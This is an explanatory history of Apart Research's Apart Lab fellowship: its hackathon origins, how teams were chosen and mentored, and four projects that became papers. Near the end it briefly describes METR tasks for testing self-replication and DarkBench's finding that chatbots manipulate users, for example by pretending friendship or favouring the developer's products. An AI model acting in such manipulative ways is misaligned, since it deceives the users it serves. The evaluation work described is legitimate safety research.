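# Apart Lab, 2023–2024: how Apart Research took hackathon teams to published AI safety papers

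## How the fellowship grew out of weekend hackathons

Apart Lab was a remote, part-time research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Apart Research, a nonprofit that Esben Kran founded in 2022, ran the fellowship alongside a series of weekend hackathons, which started earlier and were open to anyone. Apart invited the more promising hackathon teams to continue and helped them turn a rough project into an academic paper. In a funding application from the winter of 2023–24, Apart Research said the fellowship lasted three to six months and described its role as research mentorship and project management.

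### What happened in a weekend

In software, a hackathon is a short event where teams build something against a deadline. Apart asked its teams to do research instead. It called the early events Alignment Jams, after the problem of aligning an AI system with what people want from it, and called later ones research sprints.

*Join the interpretability research hackathon*, Kran's announcement of an event in November 2022, gives the timetable. Participants met at six on Friday evening, Central European Time, either online or at a site in London, Aarhus or Tallinn. An expert gave a talk on the weekend's topic, people split into teams of one to six, and work began at half past seven. Teams had to hand in a report by two on Sunday afternoon, giving them about 42 hours, including nights. An awards ceremony followed that evening. Apart supplied starter code and welcomed people who could not program.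 Few participants seem to have worked the whole weekend. At the previous event, they worked an average of 17 hours, and one won a prize while also attending a retreat.

By Sunday evening, participants had a PDF report, often some code, and any written feedback from the judges. A few also had prize money. The feedback is the best guide to what the projects still lacked. In February 2023 Apart published some of it in *Automated sandwiching and quantifying human LLM cooperation*. One team, Sophia Pung and Gabriel Mukobi, had worked on "sandwiching", a kind of experiment in which non-experts try to get correct answers from a model that knows more than they do but is unreliable. Pung and Mukobi replaced the human with a smaller language model so that researchers could run such experiments much faster. They tried two ways of questioning on 163 items from a standard multiple-choice test and got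 a negative result. Ruiqi Zhong, one of the judges, thought the idea might become a research paper if the team ran more comprehensive experiments, but called the results so far a bit weak. Another team tested how well five OpenAI models could spell words backwards. Gabriel Recchia, the other judge, admired the depth of the work for 48 hours but wondered why the sample was so small, since the team could have generated as many test words as it liked.

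These are ordinary faults, and more time would have fixed most of them. But after the weekend, a team that had perhaps met only on Friday had no supervisor and no further deadline. Yashvardhan Sharma, who backed Apart in 2023 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, commented on Apart's application to urge mentorship after the event so that the best ideas would not be dropped. By the winter of 2023–24, Apart had counted 209 projects from 19 sprints, and 24 fellows in Apart Lab during 2023. These totals suggest that even if every fellow had brought a separate project, nearly nine in ten weekend projects went no further with Apart.

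### Kran's route and the founding of Apart

Kran has described his path in a short autobiographical note. He co-founded an independent games studio that won publishing deals with Xbox and Nintendo, decided games would not do the good he wanted to do, and considered 14 technologies to find one where he might make an unusual difference. He shortlisted AI safety, along with space colonisation, gene editing and extended reality, but chose brain-computer interfaces because he considered AI too "dual-use", meaning that the same work could serve both good and harmful ends. He studied cognitive science, set up a laboratory at Aarhus University in Denmark to measure brain activity with near-infrared light, and trained a neural network on brain data to classify thoughts.

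In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to try to enter the brain-interface industry. Conversations there with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs made him reconsider how soon artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of what a human mind can do) might arrive. He also noticed that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was writing more than 15% of his code. He concluded that AI would be transformative and that making it safe was the top priority, and he founded Apart.

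The note gives no month for this, but a forum comment narrows it down. *There should be an AI safety project board* proposed a public list of research projects in need of people, and Kran replied that he was already working on something similar and gave an email address at apartresearch.com. A copy of the post on another site dates his reply to 31 March 2022. If the trip to California came first, as Kran tells it, Apart took shape in the first three months of that year, at least as a name and a web domain.

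Apart's first project was a website that collected research ideas anyone could pick up or add to. It went public that October. The launch post, *AI Safety Ideas*, made the argument that Apart later used for its fellowship. According to the post, a newcomer to the field had two main options: a part-time course with a project at the end, or three months of full-time, paid study and research in London or Berkeley. Visas, jobs, families, money or rejection kept many people from the second. Apart wanted to add open research work that took little time and didn't require moving.

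### The first hackathons

Posts on LessWrong show that Apart's hackathons began before November 2022, the starting month given in its 2023 funding application on Manifund. Its application the following winter also counts its sprints from November. The forum's *Apart Research* page lists a hackathon announcement dated 12 September 2022 and a results post dated 10 October. The announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, sets the opening for 30 September and already calls the event an Alignment Jam.

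That first weekend was about studying language models the way a psychologist studies people, by giving them prompts, recording the answers and looking for patterns, without examining the network's internals. In a comment under the announcement, the organisers said they chose the topic because it gave results quickly and because almost anyone could contribute to work on language. They also said the event was a trial to see whether a hackathon could produce real research, give participants useful experience and grow into a general way of joining the field. If it went well, they expected to repeat it with other research agendas.

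The first hackathon began on 30 September 2022 and drew 15 participants, who submitted seven projects. The second, in November, was on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and about 70 people submitted work. At the third, on 16–18 December, 34 people submitted 11 projects on testing AI systems, according to Apart Research. Apart later counted the November event as the first and has not explained why. It may have come to regard September as a pilot, or someone may have misremembered the first large event as the first one. Including September would barely change the totals, since it would add only seven projects.

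### When Apart Lab began

The fellowship has no such clear starting point. No launch announcement has come to light, and any exact date would be a guess.

The earliest known use of the name "Apart Lab" is in a draft newsletter for the fourteenth week of 2023, included in the file for Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28*. The draft invites readers to a hackathon with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and says that anyone who creates a promising project there may get "collaboration and mentorship through our Apart Lab program" afterwards. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* dates the hackathon to 14–16 April, so the name was in use by the first half of April 2023. The draft mentions the programme without introducing it, as if it already existed.

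Later in 2023, Kran responded on Manifund to Sharma's suggestion about mentorship. He wrote that Apart already had "the Apart Lab program", which helped hackathon teams finish their projects and publish them at leading machine learning venues. The application above his comment doesn't use that name, but describes working closely with the most talented teams through "an academic publication track".

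Apart was probably helping hackathon teams publish before it had a name for the practice. Alex Foote entered the November 2022 hackathon alone, and Apart says that it then "incubated" the project until it was published at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference held in early May of that year. Work on the paper must have been under way well before the conference. Apart probably began by helping one or two teams with their papers over the winter of 2022–23, and probably had a name for this work by April. By the following winter, it had become a full fellowship, with a stated length and cohorts planned for the spring.

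### The people in charge of the research

In a reply to a prospective funder, Apart Research put its team at the equivalent of two full-time people for much of 2023. It later added another member of the leadership and two half-time assistants, bringing the total to four. Apart said its small team was why it had not tried to expand sooner or to raise much money.

Two people besides Kran led the research. Fazl Barez was involved early, and Apart thanks him in *Results from the interpretability hackathon* as one of the people who made the November 2022 event possible. The 2023 Manifund application lists him as chief technology officer and Kran as chief executive. Barez was then finishing a doctorate between Edinburgh and Oxford, and had worked at Amazon and at Huawei's research arm. He had more of the academic experience that a publication programme needs than Kran, who came from start-ups and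 data science.

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier came to Apart by the route it was trying to build for others. At the November 2022 hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier competed in a team of three that studied what goes wrong when researchers edit a single fact inside a language model. About a year later, Apart's applications listed Hoelscher-Obermaier among its leaders. Hoelscher-Obermaier's profile on a mentoring site, *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*, lists a doctorate in experimental quantum physics, more than five years in start-ups as a research engineer and software developer, and a post at Apart as co-director responsible for Apart Lab.

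The date of that last change is less certain. Apart's winter application on Manifund lists two leaders, Kran as director and Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director, and leaves out Barez. Another Apart application from the same winter lists Barez as co-director and research director and Hoelscher-Obermaier as research lead. Although its leadership list looks older, Apart must have written this application after the Manifund page went up, because it links to that page. Two fellows described on Manifund as "on track" for research positions at Oxford had also secured them by the time of this application.

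Most likely, Apart went back to the Manifund page and corrected the list of leaders without changing the rest. In that case, Hoelscher-Obermaier became co-director around the turn of the year or in the months after it. Alternatively, Apart may have described a loose division of work differently to different funders, since titles may not have meant much in a team of four.

### What the fellowship was for

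In its winter application on Manifund, Apart said it wanted to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It planned to do this by getting new safety research done and training new researchers. In a 2024 description of itself, Apart used the much broader term "societal-scale risks".

Apart wanted the research to be mainly empirical, which in this field means experiments on AI models. It named interpretability, safety evaluations (tests of whether a model can or will do something dangerous), and conceptual alignment, which relies largely on argument rather than experiments.

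The fellowship kept the ideas website's aim of opening the field to outsiders. Apart promised that fellows would not have to move to London or Berkeley, and it pointed to hackathon sites in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya as evidence that it was reaching people whom other programmes missed. A weekend hackathon online required little of participants and let Apart see them work before it committed months of mentoring to them. In its reply to the funder, Apart argued that the hackathons let it find talented people who "would not be obvious targets for other funders".

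Apart thought that such people would benefit most from publishing a paper, preferably as first author. In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work. A first-author paper is evidence to doctoral programmes and laboratories that an applicant can carry research from question to result, and peer review means that someone independent has checked it. This matters most for applicants without a well-known university or supervisor. Apart called a peer-reviewed publication "close to a necessity for most research careers". It had an interest in saying so, but it also said that fellows reported spending most of the time in job interviews on their Apart Lab project.

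Renan Araujo, who had run one of the hackathons with Brazilian students and gave money to the 2023 application, doubted whether the work was good enough to justify so much attention to publishing it. He valued the events mainly as a way to find talent. But he also recognized that conferences and journals would give Apart outside criticism and that the prospect of publication would motivate participants. Kran replied that people in AI safety underrated academic publishing as a way to train researchers. A conference sets a deadline, and a team working towards it also produces a preprint, a code repository and a talk.

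## How teams were chosen and guided to a paper

Teams usually joined Apart Lab by invitation after a sprint, so the scoring of weekend projects was also the first round of admissions.

### Scoring a weekend's work

For the November 2022 interpretability hackathon, 147 people signed up, about 70 submitted work, and the judges received 25 entries. Participants first rated one another's projects on five criteria. Safety, which counted double, measured how much a result helped with understanding neural networks and aligning them in the long term. The other four were interpretability (whether the project taught anything new about how a network works inside), novelty, generality (whether the team had tested its claim on more than one or two examples) and reproducibility.

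Suppose a project scored 2 out of 5 for safety, 5 for interpretability, 4 for novelty, 3 for generality and 4 for reproducibility. The plain average is 3.6. With safety counted twice, the sum is 2 + 2 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 20, and dividing by six gives 3.33. An extra point for safety would raise the result by a third of a point, twice as much as an extra point on any other criterion. Clever work with little bearing on safety scored somewhat lower under this weighting, but it could still do well.

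Participants gave 1,085 ratings, five per review, which makes 217 reviews, or about nine per project. Everyone had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others to rate, so people could not vote only for their friends. The hosting site also lowered the scores of projects with few reviews. For example, one project with eight reviewers dropped from 2.75 to 2.59 on safety.

Neel Nanda and Kran then made the final choice without following the vote closely. They passed over the project that participants had rated highest for safety, and their first choice had come joint fourth on that criterion. This seems reasonable, since people new to a subject can judge after a weekend whether a report is clear more easily than whether it is right, but it left a lot to the taste of two people. Apart Research's *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* describes a later hackathon on business ideas, where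 the organisers picked winners with a statistical model that allowed for bias among reviewers.

However well a project was judged, the fellowship needed a team that wanted to continue. The submission form for another interpretability hackathon included a question about whether anyone on the team would like to work towards publication, and the participant cmathw answered "Maybe" in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*. The project looked for the parts of a small language model that determine whether it predicts "he" or "she" after a name. The judges placed it second, and both reviewers urged the team to take it further. One of them also suggested a better control, the kind of comment that a team could start from if it carried on. The team had compared sentences containing a name with sentences containing "That person", and the reviewer would have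 used a name of the opposite gender, to separate how the model handles gender from how it recognises that a pronoun comes next.

### From a thousand participants to 24 fellows

In 2023 Apart Research ran 17 sprints with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. It had 24 fellows that year, about one for every forty participants.

The true odds of becoming a fellow were probably better, because Apart seems to have counted everyone who signed up as a participant. A thousand participants for 170 projects is about six people per project. In November 2022 there were also about six signups per entry, but only about three people per entry submitted anything. Perhaps one in twenty of those who finished a project became a fellow. Some events produced many more fellows than others. Apart reported ten new fellows from the 168 participants in its March 2024 hackathon with METR, an organisation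 that tests what AI models can do.

Apart chose people for the work they had done and said in 2024 that it disregarded CVs. This approach has merit because a weekend project is a small sample of the job and shows whether someone can find a question, run an experiment and report the result honestly. It also lets candidates who did not attend a famous university compete on the same terms as those from Oxford.

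But a weekend hackathon favours people who work quickly. Apart presented this as a strength because the method picks out teams that can "iterate fast", though much of the work on a paper is slow. A weekend also favours people who already know the tools, and a joint report may not show that one member did most of the work. Above all, a weekend can't show whether someone will still answer messages in the third month, or have any free time once work gets busy.

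In its winter application, Apart named poor selection as a possible cause of failure, since fellows might lack the right skills or be unable to take part for logistical reasons. It proposed to aim the sprints at more suitable people and to judge candidates on both their research and how they worked with others, first during the sprint and then in "an initial trial phase". It did not specify how long the trial would last or how candidates would pass it.

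### Inside the fellowship

By autumn 2024, Apart said the fellowship lasted four to six months, with a slightly longer minimum than before. Many fellows did it alongside a job or a degree, and they were lead authors on their papers.

The clearest evidence of the workload is Apart Research's *Follow the Lab Agreement*, a list of expectations that mentions the Studio and so probably dates from late 2024 or later. The expected minimum is ten hours a week, with more for teams of fewer than three people. Over three to six months, ten hours a week comes to 130 to 260 hours per person, or three to six and a half weeks of full-time work. That is not much time for a machine learning paper, even one that builds on a pilot experiment from the sprint.

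By autumn 2024, Apart was taking teams through four stages and reviewing a deliverable at each. It does not appear to have published the names of the stages. A job notice from Apart Research (2025) gives some idea of the sequence, since it lists kickoff meetings, research proposals and drafts as part of the work.

Each team had a weekly meeting. Under *Follow the Lab Agreement*, the whole team and its mentors and project managers were expected to attend, but the fellows were responsible for setting the agenda and running the meeting. They had to work out what needed discussing, which is a large part of leading a project. Apart also organised internal peer review, connected teams with outside advisers, and helped with computing and travel to conferences.

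Fellows signed an agreement on conduct, authorship, shared funding and the handling of dangerous findings. Under Apart Research's *Authorship Contribution Guidelines*, the order of names on a paper depends on what each person contributed, and the final decision is made case by case. Apart expects a written statement of who did what, because a middle author may have built all the software for a project and have nothing to prove it. This matters to people who joined partly to get evidence of their ability. The same guidelines require members to list Apart as an affiliation, so each paper also adds to Apart's record.

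### Mentors and project managers

A research mentor advises on the research itself, for example on whether an experiment can answer the team's question. A research project manager keeps the team to its deadlines. According to the 2025 job notice, the project manager is also the team's main contact at Apart, reviews its proposals and drafts, and finds people with expertise the team lacks. This gives project managers some influence over content too. Apart Research separated the two roles more clearly in a later programme where mentors brought their own projects, with the mentor directing the research and the project manager running operations.

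Roles were probably less clearly divided in 2023, because Apart's very small team also ran the sprints. By autumn 2024 Apart employed a research project manager, Natalia Pérez-Campanero Antolín, who had a doctorate from Oxford and had supported more than 100 entrepreneurs at the Royal Society.

Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and this arrangement used little of their time. For the first half of 2024, Apart asked donors to pay for 200 hours of outside mentoring and planned to admit 30 fellows, which would have given each fellow less than seven hours on top of whatever Apart's own staff could give. *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart Research's 2026 description of its fellowships, explains that project managers provide most of the support and experts are only lightly involved, so that a shortage of mentors does not limit the number of teams. The risk is that a team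 can meet every deadline while working on a poor idea, and a project manager from another field may not notice.

Apart also used a weekly form to find out when a project was stuck. In Apart Research's undated *Weekly Progress Forms*, fellows describe how they are doing as "Help!", "Meh" or "Lookin Good". They give the date of their next deliverable, the hours they worked that week and the biggest problem they met, and they link to evidence of progress. They then set goals for the following week and name anything likely to get in the way. By default the answers go to the research mentor, and other Apart staff can read them.

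In *Filling Out Weekly Progress Forms*, Apart Research says that the form takes five to ten minutes and that it wants to learn about difficulties and help teams move faster. If a fellow reported two hours of work, the same missing dataset as the week before, and a draft due in eight days, the mentor could step in before the deadline, even if the fellow had not asked for help.

This only works if people who are falling behind fill in the form candidly. They have the most reason not to, because they may not want to admit trouble to a mentor they hope will give them a reference. Apart offered two anonymous forms for anything private, including disputes within a team, but it could not discuss a complaint with someone who didn't give their name.

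### Whether a paper was the right target

All this effort went towards a peer-reviewed paper, a target that Renan Araujo had questioned in a comment on Apart Research's 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*. He drew on an AI governance hackathon he had run that April for about 30 people. One participant, who had drifted away from the subject, led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into another fellowship. The weekend project seems to have been enough for that. If this is common, spending months turning middling work into a paper could be a waste. Araujo was not sure that the work was middling, and he asked people with more technical knowledge to look at it.

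Kran defended academic publishing mostly for the structure it provides. A conference deadline gives a part-time team with no boss a reason to drop side questions, run the missing experiments and start writing. Reviewers with no stake in Apart's success then criticise the result. Some by-products, such as public code, are useful even if the conference rejects the paper.

Kran was right that a project needs a deadline and outside criticism, and conferences offer both for little money. But he did not really answer whether the work was valuable. Conference reviewers mainly ask whether a paper is new and sound, not whether it makes AI safer, so a team writing for them may choose a small, tidy result over an important but messy one. Writing a report for an AI company or a regulator could also give a team a deadline.

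In autumn 2024, Apart relaxed the target slightly by allowing a different deliverable if it would have as much impact as a paper. In a later reply to critics, Apart said it spent most of its working hours helping people become researchers and engage with academia. It said this had made it less visible on forums such as LessWrong than it perhaps should have been if it wanted funders to notice.

### What Apart expected to go wrong

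The winter application contains a premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that their project has failed and explain why. The explanations include poor selection and a lack of "research taste", the ability to tell which problems are worth working on.

Apart thought that its own staff or its fellows might lack this. To check its own choices, it would ask outsiders for feedback on its research, work with advisers from different backgrounds and keep submitting papers to peer review. For fellows, it relied on mentors to assess each project against criteria for taste and impact, and to guide the team in meetings. The mentors probably mattered most, since peer reviewers see a project only after the team has finished it, which makes the small number of outside mentoring hours more worrying.

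The list also included information hazards, which are true findings that could help someone do harm if they became public. Apart planned to refine its publication policy and have people inside and outside the organisation review work for such risks. In its 2023 application, it reported two major cases among hackathon projects and said that it marked and retracted unsafe work and discussed next steps with the team. Withholding a fellowship paper would be harder, because the fellows would have worked on it for months and might need it for their careers. Apart also feared that its research or partnerships would help organisations trying to make AI more powerful, and said it would discuss partnerships with outside advisers.

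The premortem also covers the risk that fellows arrive keen and leave discouraged. Apart promised to collect anonymous feedback on the quality and frequency of mentoring, to change deadlines that threatened people's mental health or private lives, and to explain academic review so that fellows could put a rejection in context. Flexible deadlines conflict somewhat with Kran's case for conferences, because Apart could move only its own deadlines, and a team that missed a conference's would have to find another venue or wait.

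Apart proposed to stay in touch with graduates who left the field or did not fulfil their promise, and to pass on opportunities to them. It did not separately list the most common way part-time projects fail, in which everyone gets busy and the work slowly stops.

### The Studio

In late 2024 Apart added the Studio, a short programme between the sprint and the fellowship. Apart later said it wanted a more efficient pipeline. Before the Studio, a promising team could go straight from a weekend sprint to the fellowship, and Apart had to commit months of support to people it had seen work for two days.

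According to Apart Research, teams first had 13 to 15 days from the invitation to turn their hackathon report into a polished blog post, which also served as their application to the Studio. Reviewers wanted to see a real improvement on the weekend version. Apart suggested plainer language, better graphs, a comparison with the closest earlier work, more samples and some analysis of uncertainty. Judges had made similar complaints about projects in early 2023. Recchia, for example, asked why a team had tested so few words. Apart warned teams against trying to improve their methods at this point, because they would probably take on too much.

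Teams could then write a research proposal, which took about four weeks. They could also use it to apply for funding, and people could change teams. Apart Research's *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!* describes the work as self-driven. Participants had guides, templates and the weekly form, and could book sessions with Apart staff in a voice channel. Apart might then invite the teams whose proposals best suited the fellowship. If it turned down a proposal, it could still invite especially reliable people from that team to join another.

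The Studio amounted to the trial phase that Apart had proposed a year earlier. Apart could judge participants' reliability and free time much better from six weeks of largely unsupervised work than from a weekend, and the Studio took less staff time than a fellowship. The Studio supported 45 hackathon participants between December 2024 and November 2025. By 2026 Apart was usually inviting the top 5–20% of sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants went on to the fellowship. The others left with a published article or a proposal, if they had finished one. Apart has described these early exits as deliberate, but they mean that participants now carry more of the risk, since they may work for six weeks, normally without a stipend, before they know whether they have a place in the fellowship.

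## Four projects followed from hackathon to paper

All four projects began before Apart added the Studio. Alex Foote's method for interpreting neurons and the discovery of "loud facts" in edited language models were two of the four winning entries at the November 2022 interpretability hackathon. Philip Quirke's study of addition also grew out of an interpretability hackathon. Apart instead used the Code Red hackathon of March 2024 to find people, who then started new projects.

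### Finding what makes a neuron fire

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every token. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. This is slow, and most of a long passage may have nothing to do with the neuron.

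Over the weekend, Foote wrote a program to shorten such passages. It took the sentence that activated the neuron and removed words one at a time to find the shortest piece that still produced a similar activation. It then used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to replace each remaining word with likely alternatives, and measured the activation again. One neuron responded to the markup around a reference to a figure, with an activation of 2.90. Without the punctuation at the start, the activation fell to 0.04.

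Neel Nanda, one of the judges, loved the idea but pointed out a mistake. Foote was studying an autoregressive model, which computes each activation only from the current token and the ones before it, so it was pointless to remove or replace words after the strongest activation. In Foote's own example, four variants that changed only the end of the markup all scored exactly 2.90.

Nanda became a co-author of the published work. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a short paper from April, dealt with the objection by discarding everything after the token with the strongest activation. It also reversed the pruning. The new program starts with that token alone and adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its value in the full passage. Suppose a neuron scores 4 in the full passage, 0.5 on the token alone, 1.2 with one earlier token and 2.3 with two. The program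 stops after adding two, because 2.3 is more than half of 4.

The program then hides each remaining token in turn to measure its importance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the activation with the token hidden to the activation with it visible. If hiding a token lowers the activation from 2.3 to 0.46, the token's importance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The program keeps tokens that score above 0.75 and replaces the others with a blank that matches anything. As in the weekend version, BERT suggests substitutes for the important tokens. The program then merges all the resulting strings into a graph. One graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" when certain other words come before it.

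A graph can also predict where the neuron will fire in new text, so researchers can check how well it explains the neuron. This was probably the most important addition to the weekend project. In *Neuron to Graph*, a longer paper from that May, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. They built each graph from ten passages and tested it on ten others. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of predicted firings that were real with the share of real firings that the graph predicted. A perfect score is 1.

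The average fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A list of the tokens that had ever activated the neuron, ignoring context, scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers. Context therefore helped, but the graphs missed a lot in the deeper layers, where neurons often respond to abstract ideas. The test was also fairly easy, because the model was designed to make its neurons more interpretable and all the passages came from the 20 that activated each neuron most.

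The project was probably published at an ICLR 2023 workshop, since Apart Research mentions only workshop tracks at ICLR in its summary of that year's papers.

### Loud facts

Model editing changes a single fact in a trained language model by adjusting some of its internal numbers, without retraining the whole model. At the same hackathon, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Jochem Hölscher tested ROME, an editing method that alters one layer. They used it to teach a model that the Louvre is in Rome, then looked for side effects.

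They found that the model did not draw the obvious conclusions from an edit, so it placed the Louvre in Rome but not in Italy. The edit also affected unrelated questions. After any mention of the Louvre, the model tended to answer them with "Rome", and it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" the same way. The team called this a "loud fact".

ROME's developers had tested it for side effects with a measure called specificity, and it had done well. The test uses CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. In one entry, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The tester then asks about Montesquieu and other French speakers, and the model passes if it still assigns French a higher probability than English. But none of these questions mentions Darrieux, and mentioning the edited subject triggers a loud fact.

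By Sunday the team had proposed a harder measure and predicted that it would expose the problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) built it and ran it on three models in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before every question, so the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes just before the sentence about Montesquieu that the model has to complete. The table shows how often GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, preferred the right answer. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning here means a restricted form of ordinary training on the new fact.

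| Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

Even the unedited model lost 20 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat recent words in their input, so the edit caused only part of ROME's 46-point fall. Subtracting the unedited model's fall leaves 26 points for ROME and 22 for MEMIT, but only 5 for fine-tuning. Among the editing methods, MEMIT scored best on the old test and fine-tuning scored best on the new one. Fine-tuning still does worse when someone rephrases the question, so it was not the better method overall.

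Another weakness of the old measure was that it compared only two words, the original answer and the new one. If an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome also made "Vatican" more likely, the test would miss it. The paper therefore added the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the edit. It is the sum, over all words *w*, of P(*w*) × log(P(*w*) / P\*(*w*)), where P is the probability before the edit and P\* the probability after it. If the edit changes nothing, the result is zero. The divergence was about five times as high on the new questions as on the old ones for ROME and eleven times as high for MEMIT on GPT-J.

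According to Apart Research, the paper appeared at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing. The paper left out the work on logical consequences. Its acknowledgements credit the hackathon with the first versions of the experiments and thank Hölscher, who was not an author. Hoelscher-Obermaier later ran Apart Lab.

Later researchers confirmed the effect and found more faults in the tests. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that models edited with ROME wrongly gave the edited answer in more than half of tests when the edited subject appeared in the context. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that an unedited Llama 3 model agreed with the official answers to only about a third of the questions in another standard set.

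### How a small network adds

Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no experience of AI. Apart published an unsigned comment in which a fellow described the hackathon as "a tough weekend" that brought "some (little) progress" and encouraging feedback. The fellow was almost certainly Quirke, since Apart later printed a nearly identical line under his name. The weekend probably produced little, and most of the research must have come afterwards.

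In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to add five-digit numbers, then worked out how it did so. The network had one layer and three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Its training covered fewer than two million of the ten billion possible sums, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

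People usually add from the right and carry as they go. The network writes its answer from the left, so it has to compute whether the thousands digit needs a carry before it writes the hundreds digit. It does this with three heads that process three columns at once. One adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry they produce. Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less. The third checks whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more. The network then adds one to the thousands digit if the hundreds carry, or if the hundreds add up to 9 and the tens carry.

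In 12,345 + 23,672, the thousands digits sum to 5. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the tens. The tens digits sum to 11, so the carry passes through the hundreds, and the network writes 6 in the thousands place. In the hundreds place, it adds the carry to 9 and writes 0. The units sum to 7 and carry nothing, so the tens digit is 1. The network's answer, 36,017, is correct.

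If the second number is 23,655 instead, the thousands digits still make 5 and the hundreds still make 9, but the tens make 4 + 5 = 9, which doesn't produce a carry on its own either. The carry starts in the units, where 5 + 5 = 10, and has to pass through two columns to reach the thousands. None of the heads attends to the units digits when the network works out the thousands digit, so it would write 5, giving 35,000 instead of 36,000. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then confirmed that the network did badly on such sums. If every digit is equally likely, about one five-digit sum in 75 contains a chain of carries like this.

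They also tested the explanation by disabling one head at a time. Disabling the head that they thought added the digits raised the network's average error on sums with no carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. A second network, trained from a different random starting point, behaved similarly. Some of the explanation remained unproven, including how the network combines the three results. The network also seemed to calculate the first two digits of the answer using a variant of the method that Quirke and Barez did not work out.

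The paper appeared at ICLR 2024. Both authors listed Apart as an affiliation and thanked Apart Lab for support, Hoelscher-Obermaier for comments on a draft and Clement Neo for help with the figures. They cited Foote's work as one of the tools that partly automate this kind of analysis. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a multi-layer network that combines carries from several columns before it writes the first digit, as 12,345 + 23,655 requires.

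By autumn 2024 Quirke was a project manager at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. He had told Apart that if he got a job in the field, it would be because of Apart Lab. In late 2025 Apart Research also described him as a research lead at Martian, an AI company, and credited him with five papers and $90,000 in grants. Apart chose to publicise a graduate who had done well, but the paper must have helped him, since he had no earlier research in AI.

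### The Code Red hackathon

METR wanted many tasks for testing whether AI systems could, for example, copy themselves or carry out research without help. One sample task was to monitor a shop's website and send a message when graphics processors came into stock. For the weekend of 22–24 March 2024, METR offered to pay participants for such tasks.

Apart Research's *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon* offered $20 for a good idea and $200 for a specification, which included the exact prompt and a description of what the system could use, and took two to six hours. An implementation was working code for the task, which a person had to try out first. It paid three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, plus a possible bonus, so a task that took an engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500.

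The 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 specifications and 28 implementations. The ten who joined Apart Lab had all contributed to implementations, the hardest part of the work. Six were leaving careers in technology and cybersecurity, and four were students. They started five research projects. Six months later, workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had accepted two papers, and three projects were still in progress.

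*CryptoFormalEval* tests whether a language model can find security flaws in cryptographic protocols, the rules that computers follow to communicate securely. The model has to use Tamarin, a program that checks such protocols by formal proof. The 2024 models made varied mistakes. On one protocol, Claude 3 Haiku could not write valid Tamarin code. Claude 3 Opus did well until the last step, when it suggested a fix for the flaw instead of saving the attack as instructed. *CrypFormBench* (2026) is a larger test on the same subject and covers seven formal languages.

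"Rethinking CyberSecEval" reviewed and criticised the tests Meta used to assess its Llama models on cybersecurity. Apart says the team delivered the critique to Meta staff at a conference. "MEQA" (2025) extended this sort of criticism to several cybersecurity benchmarks, using a language model to help score them. Most of the benchmarks did well on reproducibility and ease of comparing results.

Apart did not name the three unfinished projects, but one may have been DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. In a 2025 funding application, Apart described a Code Red participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, who joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". Soon after the hackathon, he also contributed to an Apart Lab project that he later presented at ICLR 2025, where it was selected for an oral, a talk reserved for a small share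 of papers. The participant was almost certainly Sami Jawhar, whom Apart has since named as someone who joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. He is a co-author of DarkBench, with METR as his affiliation.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used three other models to judge the replies. The prompts were meant to elicit six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products or pretending to be the user's friend. On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48% of conversations, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These figures do not show how often people met such behaviour in everyday use, because the prompts were designed to provoke it and the test left out the hidden instructions that commercial products use. All the models are now well out of date. Apart says the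 work led the EU's AI Office to invite Kran to give technical assistance on testing for manipulation.

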